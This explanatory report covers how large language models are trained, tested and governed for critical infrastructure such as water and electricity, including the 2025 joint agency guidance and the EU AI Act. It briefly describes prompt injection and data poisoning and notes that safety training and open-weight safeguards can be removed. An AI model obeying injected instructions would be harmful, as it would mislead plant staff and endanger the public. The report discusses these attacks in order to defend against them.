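# Training, choosing and verifying large language models for critical infrastructure

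## What infrastructure operators need from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and can then produce text, such as answers, summaries, code or commands for other programs. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and health care. Operators, the organisations that run these systems, have started to buy, adapt and test language models, mostly for office work and occasionally for work closer to the machinery. A wrong answer that might waste an afternoon in an office can damage equipment or hurt people in a plant, so an operator needs good reasons to trust a model before using it.

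### One plant and three possible jobs

A water-treatment plant, for example, takes in river water, adds a chemical that makes the dirt clump together, and filters out the clumps. A dosing pump then adds chlorine to kill germs. Sensors measure the flow of water and the chlorine left in it. Small industrial computers, called controllers, compare each reading with a target value, or setpoint, and speed the dosing pump up or slow it down. The setpoint for chlorine might be 1 milligram per litre. Control-room staff watch the readings and change the setpoint when conditions in the river change.

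The sensors, controllers and screens are operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, not the office computers that handle e-mail and invoices. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. At this plant, a protection circuit stops the chlorine pump whenever the water stops flowing, because chlorine would otherwise collect in the pipe and reach the nearest customers in one concentrated dose. A fence around the chlorine store also makes the plant safer, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not have to act at the right moment.

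Suppose a water company uses a language model to search its manuals. A technician asks how to restart the dosing pump after a power cut and gets an answer with a page reference. The technician can catch a wrong answer by checking the page, though a tired technician may not bother.

Now suppose the model receives live readings and suggests that staff raise the chlorine setpoint to 1.4. A person still decides, but may have only a few minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI encourages "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, adds that staff who rely heavily on AI can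 lose their manual skills. Staff would need those skills to recognise a bad suggestion.

Finally, the company could let the model change the setpoint itself, with nobody checking the change before it affects the water. The protection circuit would still be there, but it guards only against the faults its designers foresaw. It will stop the pump when the flow stops, but it will not detect a steady dose that is slightly too low to kill the bacteria. This use comes closest to what the agencies advise against when they say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

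The same model could do all three jobs, but the jobs differ in how far a mistake can spread before somebody catches it. Operators should demand more evidence for jobs where a mistake can spread further.

### How developers make a model

Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the training text into short pieces, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a run of these pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece.

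Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A water company will therefore start from a model that someone else has trained.

A newly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of a helpful answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the plant, these might be engineers' questions paired with approved answers. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that an automatic check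 finds correct.

Safety training uses these same methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests and keep to the limits its developer sets. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, rather than adding a separate safety device like the circuit on the chlorine pump. Further fine-tuning can therefore disturb it.

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure. Runs start from random values, so two runs with identical data and settings can produce models that behave differently. An operator should therefore judge a candidate model, meaning a specific version considered for a specific use, rather than a brand or product family.

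### How a model becomes a working tool

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Operators need other software to make it useful, and most will spend more effort on that software than on the model.

Retrieval is the simplest addition. When the technician asks about the dosing pump, a search program picks out a few passages from the plant's documents and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then answer from the current manual without any change to its weights. This works only as well as the search. If the index still contains last year's procedure, the model may accurately summarize that instead of the current one.

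Tools let a language model's output trigger actions. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as one to set chlorine to 1.4, and ordinary software recognises the request and carries it out. The operator can set firm limits in that software, so that it rejects any value above 2, for example. Such a limit blocks absurd values, but the software will still carry out a request with a plausible wrong value.

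An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. An agent asked to find out why chlorine is falling might fetch the sensor history, look up the last calibration, run a calculation and open a work order. Errors accumulate over these steps. If each of 20 steps had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). This estimate is too low for much office work, where an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but some steps in a plant cannot be undone.

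### Why answers vary and why nobody can simply read the program

Developers usually build some randomness into the choice of each piece of text. The model gives each possible next piece *i* a score *z_i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

The number *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, a correct dose and an incorrect one, and the odds at *T* = 1 favour the correct dose by 9 to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and near zero the model almost always picks the higher-scoring continuation. An operator who wants consistent answers can choose a low temperature, but if the wrong dose has the higher score, lowering the temperature makes the model give that dose more often.

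Some variation remains even then. Tiny rounding differences inside the computer can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the reply. The surrounding system also changes. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies, which makes AI systems hard to reproduce. An engineer who wants to recreate last month's answer needs last month's documents and settings as well as the same model.

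An engineer can read the program in a conventional controller. It contains rules such as "if flow falls below 5 litres per second, stop the dosing pump", and if the program is small, a patient engineer can check every combination of conditions. The code that runs a language model is mostly multiplication. An enormous set of weights determines the model's answer, and an engineer cannot find the chlorine limit by reading them.

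Researchers disagree about how much of a model's inner workings they can learn to read. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now argues that most of a model's neurons, its small processing units, are readable, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). An operator need not wait for the outcome, because even a perfect list of what each neuron responds to would not guarantee what the model will produce when a sensor is broken. CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. For now, an operator has to rely mainly on testing and on limits outside the model.

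### Three decisions that operators should keep apart

An operator first decides whether to buy a finished system, build its own, or have a vendor adapt an existing one. Fine-tuning on plant records may teach a model the local vocabulary, but it may also leave traces of sensitive data in the weights. Retrieval keeps the records separate from the model, which makes them easier to correct or remove.

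To choose between models, operators often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They must also decide whether to use a model over the internet or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. EPRI Journal, the magazine of the US-based Electric Power Research Institute, suggests that utilities consider open-weight models for sensitive work but test them on tasks from their own field. Another advantage of a downloaded model is that nobody else can suddenly change it, but its safeguards are easier to remove.

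Approving a model for use requires a standard based on the plant and its hazards, set before anyone sees the scores. A benchmark ranks candidates, but the top-ranked model may still be unfit for the job. If five models give the wrong chlorine dose in 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 9% of cases, none of them should be installed, even though the first is clearly the best.

### Who knows what

Different organisations hold the facts needed for these decisions. The model's developer knows what went into training and how the model performed in internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data, evaluations and safety as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies protect trade secrets. The equipment vendor knows which version of the model is in its product, where it runs and what data leave the site. Only the operator knows local details, such as a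 flow sensor that sticks in cold weather or an alarm that the night shift ignores because it is nearly always false.

Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that, under European law, the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot's examples are job applications and loans, but a water company that has to explain a wrong chemical dose could be in the same position unless its contracts already gave it access to the vendor's records.

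### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking whether it serves the real need.

The specification for the plant's search tool might require it to cite the correct page of the current manual for 95% of 200 test questions. If it does, it passes verification. But it could still be useless to technicians on the night shift if the company's engineers wrote the test questions in full sentences, while the technicians type part of an alarm code with wet gloves on. Validation means having those technicians try the tool with the questions they really ask.

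A language model is harder to verify than a controller because it accepts any sentence rather than a known set of signals. No test can cover every input, so the specification has to be statistical. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred correct answers out of 300 therefore support a claim of less than 1% error. That may be enough for searching manuals, but a model that resets the chlorine dose every 15 minutes makes 96 changes a day, and at a 1% error rate it would get about one of them wrong each day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which only validation can establish.

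### What utilities do with language models now

Utilities mostly apply language models to documents. EPRI Journal's *Benchmarking Large Language Models for the Electric Power Sector* lists summarising technical papers, answering engineering questions and drafting procedures among the uses electricity companies are exploring.

UAI's *Operationalizing Gen AI* (2026) reports a poll from an August session of the Utility Analytics Institute, an industry group, with panellists from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, Duke Energy and Austin Energy. Nine of 11 respondents were running pilots, one was putting uses into production and one was expanding across several business areas. Asked where they were focusing, with more than one answer allowed, seven of 10 chose employee productivity, five chose document search, five chose agents and workflow automation, and only two chose grid, operations or engineering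 work. The sample is very small, and it probably overstates how far the industry has got because the respondents were keen enough to attend.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, is rolling out several hundred licences for Google's Gemini, Utility Dive (2026) reported in September. It wants to use generative AI for first drafts and agents for multi-step processes, but declined to say which processes. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* reports that Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI tools to optimise power use and chemical dosing. Xylem is a vendor with an interest in the subject, and "optimise" could mean producing a weekly report for an engineer or sending commands directly to a pump.

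Statistics about "AI" in utilities need similar care, since much of that AI is not a language model. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and older predictive methods can do much of that work. In September 2026, New York's regulators ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses after finding the actual extent "unclear", as Utility Dive reported.

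Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. S&P Global (2026) found heavy investment among utilities and oil and gas firms even though short-term returns had been inconsistent. In the institute's poll, governance and risk received the most votes as an obstacle, with four of 11, followed by getting staff to change how they work, with three. In an opinion article for Utility Dive, Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy, blamed scattered data, control systems designed decades ago and employees' distrust of machine recommendations. The American Water Works Association reported that 56% of respondents to its survey expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy on AI use. *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*, in Water Finance & Management, dates the survey to September and October 2025, so the share without a policy may have fallen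 since.

The obstacle most specific to language models is the lack of an audit trail. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that inconsistent and unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace which material an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why. A utility can largely recover the material and actions by storing each question, the passages retrieved, the model version, the reply and any action that followed. The reason is harder to recover because it lies in the model's weights.

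## The 2025 international guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the American NSA and FBI and the national cyber-security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The oil company BP and several firms that sell network and security products also contributed. The advice covers machine learning in general, including language models and agents, and much of it is ordinary security practice such as encryption and access control. The agencies also discuss where language models usually run, what an operator should find out before buying AI, and the order in which to test it.

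### Where language models fit in a plant

The agencies sort industrial computing by the Purdue model, a scheme named after the American university where it originated. It arranges equipment in levels, starting with the devices that touch the physical process and ending with the office network. The water-treatment plant described earlier would divide up roughly like this:

| Level | What it contains | At the water plant | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
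|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Flow and chlorine sensors, dosing pump | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that speeds up or slows down the pump | Small predictive models that spot odd readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control-room screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, making recommendations to staff |
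| 4 and 5 | Business networks | E-mail, invoices, work planning | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported plant data |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies are describing current practice and do not forbid other uses. They list AI recommendations to control-room staff at level 3 without specifying the kind of model, so a language model that suggests a new chlorine setpoint could fit there.

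Uses at a high level can also cause harm. A tool that searches manuals can run entirely on the business network, but its index may hold network diagrams and control logic, which the agencies count among the data most valuable to attackers. A water company that puts all of this in one searchable place makes it easier to find for both its technicians and anyone who breaks in.

The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system and give that system no standing connection back in. If the link is one-way, a wrong answer from a language model on the business network can affect a pump only if someone acts on it. This also limits the harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The attacker might still make the model give bad advice, but could not use it to send commands to the plant.

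### What counts as a safety decision

The agencies' firmest statement about language models is the warning, quoted earlier, against letting them make safety decisions. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and note that it can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies define safety as functional safety. Stopping the chlorine pump when the water stops flowing is plainly a safety decision. Choosing the normal chlorine setpoint is less clearly one, because many engineers would call it process control, even though too low a dose can leave dangerous bacteria in the water. The agencies' examples of systems that can harm people include those that deliver chemical agents, so a careful operator would count the setpoint too, though a vendor with a product to sell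 might not. The operator should therefore write down which decisions count before it talks to vendors.

CISA and ASD's ACSC are more permissive about control that falls outside the warning. They advise operators to limit AI control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. But for cases in which AI changes control logic directly, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person has to step in.

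The guidance also says every AI-enabled process should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. At the water plant, the controller could override the model and return to the last setpoint staff chose whenever measured chlorine leaves a band of 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre. This won't work if the chlorine sensor has drifted, because the model and the fallback will both rely on the same false reading. That is a good reason to install an independent sensor.

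### Questions to settle before buying

The agencies start by asking whether the operator needs AI at all. An established method may be enough, and it will usually be easier to test. For example, the water company's controller already adjusts the dose, so a vendor should have to show what a language model would add. The operator also has to account for the extra hardware, the new openings for attackers and the staff needed to maintain the system.

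Vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices, so a company could acquire it by replacing an old control panel. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want purchase contracts to require the vendor to describe every AI feature. The vendor should also say where the model runs and list the product's software components in a bill of materials. The operator should have a data policy that states whether the vendor may train on plant data, and should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection.

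The vendor should also tell the operator if it discovers signs that the AI can give improper advice. Ordinary security notices cover only flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a model may recommend the wrong dose without having such a flaw. However, every language model sometimes gives bad advice, so the contract needs a more precise trigger for notice, such as any recommended dose outside the legal range.

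Finally, the contract should specify when AI features can be switched on or off, and the operator should control the switching. This may be the most useful item on the list, because switching the AI off works even against faults that nobody has foreseen. But it only helps if the plant can run without the AI, which the operator can test by switching the AI off for a shift while experienced staff are present.

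The agencies suggest that operators learn how a vendor tested its product, but their list of vendor disclosures does not include error rates. A vendor could describe its test equipment at length without revealing how often the model was wrong. An operator should ask for the number of test cases, the number of failures and the exact version tested.

### A worked requirement for a generator

The agencies illustrate a business case with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The project would succeed if it cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and raised overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of running time, speed and quality, by 10%. The system's data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth, and erroneous alarms must be "rare".

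These targets are much better than a general wish for fewer breakdowns, because the organisation can check whether it has met them. But they mostly measure business results, which arrive only after the system is running. The example sets no minimum share of failures that the model must catch and no maximum rate of false alarms. The only risk it names is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do much more damage.

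The downtime target is also hard to measure. Suppose a company averages eight generator failures a year, each causing the same downtime. A year with six failures would meet the 25% target. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate, the company would have six or fewer in about 31% of years even if the vendor's product had no effect.

Any figure for false alarms would also need to be compared with how often real faults occur, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise elsewhere in the document. Suppose a company owns 100 generators, of which two will fail in the next 30 days. A model that catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines would produce, on average, 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. Although both percentages might look good, nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and maintenance crews would soon learn to ignore them.

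Language models also need separate limits for errors of different severity. If a model suggests chlorine doses, the water company should set one limit on how often its suggestions are wasteful and a far stricter one on how often they could make somebody ill, because a single accuracy score would not distinguish between the two.

### From a desktop test to a running plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin on equipment set aside for testing. Early tests can be low-fidelity, imitating the plant only roughly, so that engineers can run many tests and make changes quickly. The water company could give the model a year of recorded readings and compare the doses it suggests with those the engineers would have chosen. If the model confuses milligrams with grams, the company loses only a little time.

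Operators then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including hardware in the loop, where engineers connect real control equipment to a computer that simulates the rest of the plant. The water company would use the same type of controller as in the plant but simulate the flow, the chlorine and the pump. Such a test can reveal that a command arrives too late or that the controller misreads the format of a number. Where physical effects do not matter, the agencies suggest using software versions of the controllers to save time.

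The operator should move the system into the plant only after sufficient testing outside production, and the agencies describe this move as a step for additional testing. The company could begin by recording the chlorine model's suggestions without showing them to control-room staff. Engineers would then see how the model performs during real storms and sensor faults, without the risk of staff following a bad suggestion.

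The order is sensible because it exposes the least damaging mistakes first. Its weakness is that the agencies do not define "sufficient", so companies could say they had followed the advice after very different amounts of testing. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a company that ran 20 tests without an error could claim an error rate below 15%, while one that ran 20,000 without an error could claim a rate below 0.015%.

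### No pass mark and no way to rank candidates

The agencies state that everything in the document is voluntary, unlike the duties that European law imposes for some AI systems in infrastructure. An operator can still make much of the advice binding on its vendors by copying it into contracts, but the document contains no pass mark to copy. The agencies tell operators to return to non-AI systems when performance falls below a threshold, but they don't specify the threshold. Their testing section also contains no method for comparing candidate models.

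There is a good case for leaving the numbers to each sector, since a single failure rate would be needlessly strict for some uses and dangerously lax for others. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that sectors have their own safety states and procedures, and that timing requirements vary significantly between them. Protection equipment on a power line may have to act within a fraction of a second, while control-room staff at a water plant may have minutes to correct a dose. The safe response also differs. Stopping a chlorine pump is often safe for a while, but shutting down a regional grid is the accident its operator is trying to prevent.

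Some regulators are already working out terms for the use of AI in their own industries. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has produced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, with a section on testing and illustrative risk tiers. Bank examiners understand the consequences of a wrong credit decision, but they would be poor judges of a wrong chlorine dose when treating water.

Many operators, however, lack the money and staff to fill the gaps themselves. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from CSET at Georgetown University, includes resource disparities among its findings. A national power company can hire statisticians to design its tests, but a rural water district with a handful of employees will probably accept whatever the vendor offers.

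Functional safety engineers combine common rules with local judgement. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. A protection system that has to act only occasionally must fail in fewer than one in 10 demands to meet level 1, and fewer than one in 1,000 to meet level 3. Engineers in each industry then decide which level a particular hazard requires. Regulators cannot simply apply this scale to language models, because the standard handles software mainly by prescribing how people should write and check it, and nobody writes a model's weights by hand. But the standard shows that regulators could agree on a common scale without imposing the same limit on everyone.

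The case for local rules is much weaker for comparing models. For both water and electricity, a fair comparison means giving every model the same tasks under the same conditions, repeating the tests, and reporting how much of the difference could be due to chance. The agencies could have described such a method without setting a limit for anyone. They warn that current international AI standards are mostly aligned with office computing, so operators cannot count on finding a ready-made comparison method in those standards.

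### NIST's plan for a more specific profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may fill some of these gaps. Its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds. On 7 April 2026, NIST announced a profile that adapts the framework to critical infrastructure.

In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline a planned profile that would help operators decide what makes an AI system trustworthy and pass those requirements on to developers and vendors. They list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's strict requirements. They also want to support rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

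A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. This would help the water company's engineers reproduce a fault, but the model could still recommend the same dangerous dose every time. A reworded question is a different input, so operators who ask for determinism should also test many wordings.

Fail-safe operation means that a system moves to a safe condition when something goes wrong, and graceful degradation means that it loses abilities gradually instead of failing all at once. Components other than the language model can provide both. Sheh and Stanley's examples include a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, and plant monitoring that detects conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified the system. Both ideas would suit the water plant, where a conventional controller could enforce the dose limits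 and disregard the model's output during a flood unlike anything in its tests.

Sheh and Stanley also include agents that respond to cyber-attacks autonomously, provided that developers have tested and verified the limits on what the agents can do. This use is more ambitious than most in the joint guidance, so the missing details matter more. An agent that disconnects a suspicious computer may stop an attack, or it may cut control-room staff off from the pumps. The profile will have to specify how much testing is enough to tell which outcome is more likely.

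NIST does not appear to have published a public draft of the infrastructure profile by early December 2026. In June, it still listed only the concept note on its framework page and said it was also revising the underlying framework. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025), which NIST published as a draft in December 2025, is a separate profile about cyber-security. Operators buying systems now will have to write their own requirements.

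### Carnegie's warning about dependence

A year after the joint guidance appeared, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper on how infrastructure can remain resilient as it comes to depend on AI. *Load-Bearing* argues that the United States is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

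The comparison is reasonable, though it fits some uses better than others. Pendleton and colleagues write about AI in general and describe it as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. Utilities mostly use language models for documents, so most operators probably still have time to decide how much to depend on them.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the companies supplying these are starting to need AI. If a storm cut power to the data centre running the model that a utility uses to plan its repairs, the utility would lose the tool just when it needed it. The joint guidance partly covers this case, since it includes asking vendors whether their products can work without a constant connection.

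A failure is harder for an operator to deal with when many other operators share it. If 50 utilities rent the same model, a faulty update could affect all 50 at once. Even if each had tested its own system properly and kept a sensible backup, they could all need help from the same few contractors. A utility cannot see this risk in its own test results, so a regulator or industry body would have to keep track of which operators rely on which models.

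Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. This would weaken one of the main protections in the joint guidance, because returning to manual control requires staff who still know how to run the plant manually. An operator that counts the savings from a smaller night shift as a benefit of AI should also count the loss of people who could take over from it.

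The remedies in the Carnegie paper draw on established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems. Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments and businesses to carry them out now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. A water utility, for example, can remove a tool that searches manuals in an afternoon. But if a model has set the chlorine dose for five years and the engineers who used to do it have retired, the utility may need months to train their replacements.

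## What European law requires of high-risk AI in infrastructure

The international guidance is voluntary, but some operators in the European Union will soon have legal duties on the same subject. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict conditions on systems it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 2, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

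Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or pays someone to develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and having competent staff oversee the system. A large provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

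### What counts as a safety component

Lawmakers rewrote the definition of "safety component" in an amending regulation in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

The test of what happens if the system fails matters more for language models, because few vendors will advertise one as a safety device. Suppose a vendor sells a model that adjusts a water plant's chlorine dose to save chemicals. Too low a dose could make people ill. The amended Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or user assistance. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, so the vendor cannot avoid the duties by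 calling its product an optimiser.

Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, is narrower. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A fire alarm fits this description, but the chlorine model arguably does not, since the plant cannot function without dosing. On that reading, the duties would cover the fire alarm but not the most essential software in the plant. A recital can guide how courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the amended Article 6 should prevail. Courts have not ruled on this because the duties do not yet apply.

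### Manual search, switching advice and automatic shutdown

Control-room staff at an electricity grid company open and close switches to route power around faults and isolate lines for repair. A mistake can cut off a hospital or send current down a line a crew is working on. The company might use a language model to search its manuals, advise on switching, or shut equipment down automatically.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) are meant to help companies classify such uses, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples. Using a model to search manuals is probably not high-risk, because the Commission excludes AI that helps staff use a technical guide for network maintenance. That example, however, comes from digital infrastructure rather than electricity. A model that shuts equipment down when it detects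 danger is high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent harm. The Commission also treats AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre as high-risk.

Switching advice is harder to classify. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. Yet it excludes a system that warns staff of a coming outage, even though they may respond by switching loads. It reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That may be fair for a warning, but it does not cover a model that tells staff to close the wrong switch.

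Human involvement does not affect classification under the draft, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so having a person approve each action does not stop a system from being high-risk. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that a system that produces a specific recommendation does not qualify for the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. A grid company would be wise to treat switching advice as high-risk whenever a wrong recommendation could hurt someone. A model that only produces text can also be high-risk, since the Commission's high-risk examples include a tool that translates between a transport control centre and its drivers.

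McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway", which is consistent with the draft's long list of exclusions. But the draft predates the July amendments, and some exclusions are hard to reconcile with them. For example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could disrupt the electricity supply, but excludes such forecasts because they have no direct link to harm. The amended Article 6 does not require a direct link.

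The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day (2026) reports that national authorities are likely to use the guidelines as a benchmark. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### Duties on training data and testing

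Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set before testing. For switching advice, the threshold might be at most one dangerous recommendation in 1,000 realistic cases.

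Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. The provider must document where the data came from and look for gaps. For example, records from five mild winters are not enough for a model that will advise staff during ice storms.

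Article 10's data requirements suit a small predictive model better than a language model. The grid company can check the 5,000 examples it used for fine-tuning, but it has never seen the pretraining text, which nobody could make complete or free of errors. Article 10 does not specify how far a company that adapts a model is responsible for the pretraining data. The company can do the most to comply through its test data, which it fully controls.

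Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, a disclosure missing from the joint guidance's list for vendors. It must also make the system resilient to faults, for example with a backup, and guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to make the model malfunction. A provider can meet the cybersecurity requirement by satisfying the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Satisfying that act would not address the risk of a plausible but dangerous switching instruction, which can occur without any attack.

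### Who performs the assessment

Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this check itself for the infrastructure uses in Annex III. It reviews its quality management, technical documentation and development process, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Small and medium-sized companies may use simplified documentation but must reach the same level of protection.

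Independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, take part mainly when the AI is also a safety component of a product whose own rules require them, as with some pressure equipment. The Commission can extend independent assessment to infrastructure systems without new legislation.

National authorities supervise these systems. The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems in which one company makes both the model and the product around it, but left infrastructure systems with the national authorities. These authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market, but nobody outside the company has to look at the test results before the model is deployed.

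### When an operator becomes the provider

An operator can take on the provider's duties without training a model. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A grid company would do this if it bought a general office assistant and used it to advise on switching. It would also become the provider if it substantially modified a system that was already high-risk. If the company builds its own system around a downloaded or rented model, it is the provider from the start, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that put their own systems into service for their own use.

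Responsibility for the underlying model is a separate matter. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on plant records will take far less than that, so it will not make a company the provider of a new model.

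When a company becomes the provider of a system by changing its purpose, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. For a grid company, the list of failure modes may be more useful than any benchmark score. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of office assistants has good reason to include this restriction in its terms, so the operator needs to read them before it designs anything.

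Operators can get information in two other ways. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose models. In practice, a small water company would probably struggle to get an agreement from a developer whose model it downloaded. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a description of the models' capabilities and limitations, and of the type and origin of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model is among the most powerful, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. None of these rules entitles an operator to inspect the training data itself.

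### Application dates and missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws will now apply from 2 August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since August 2025.

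Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid much of the work by installing its model in November 2027, before the duties begin, but avoiding them is a poor reason to rush the installation.

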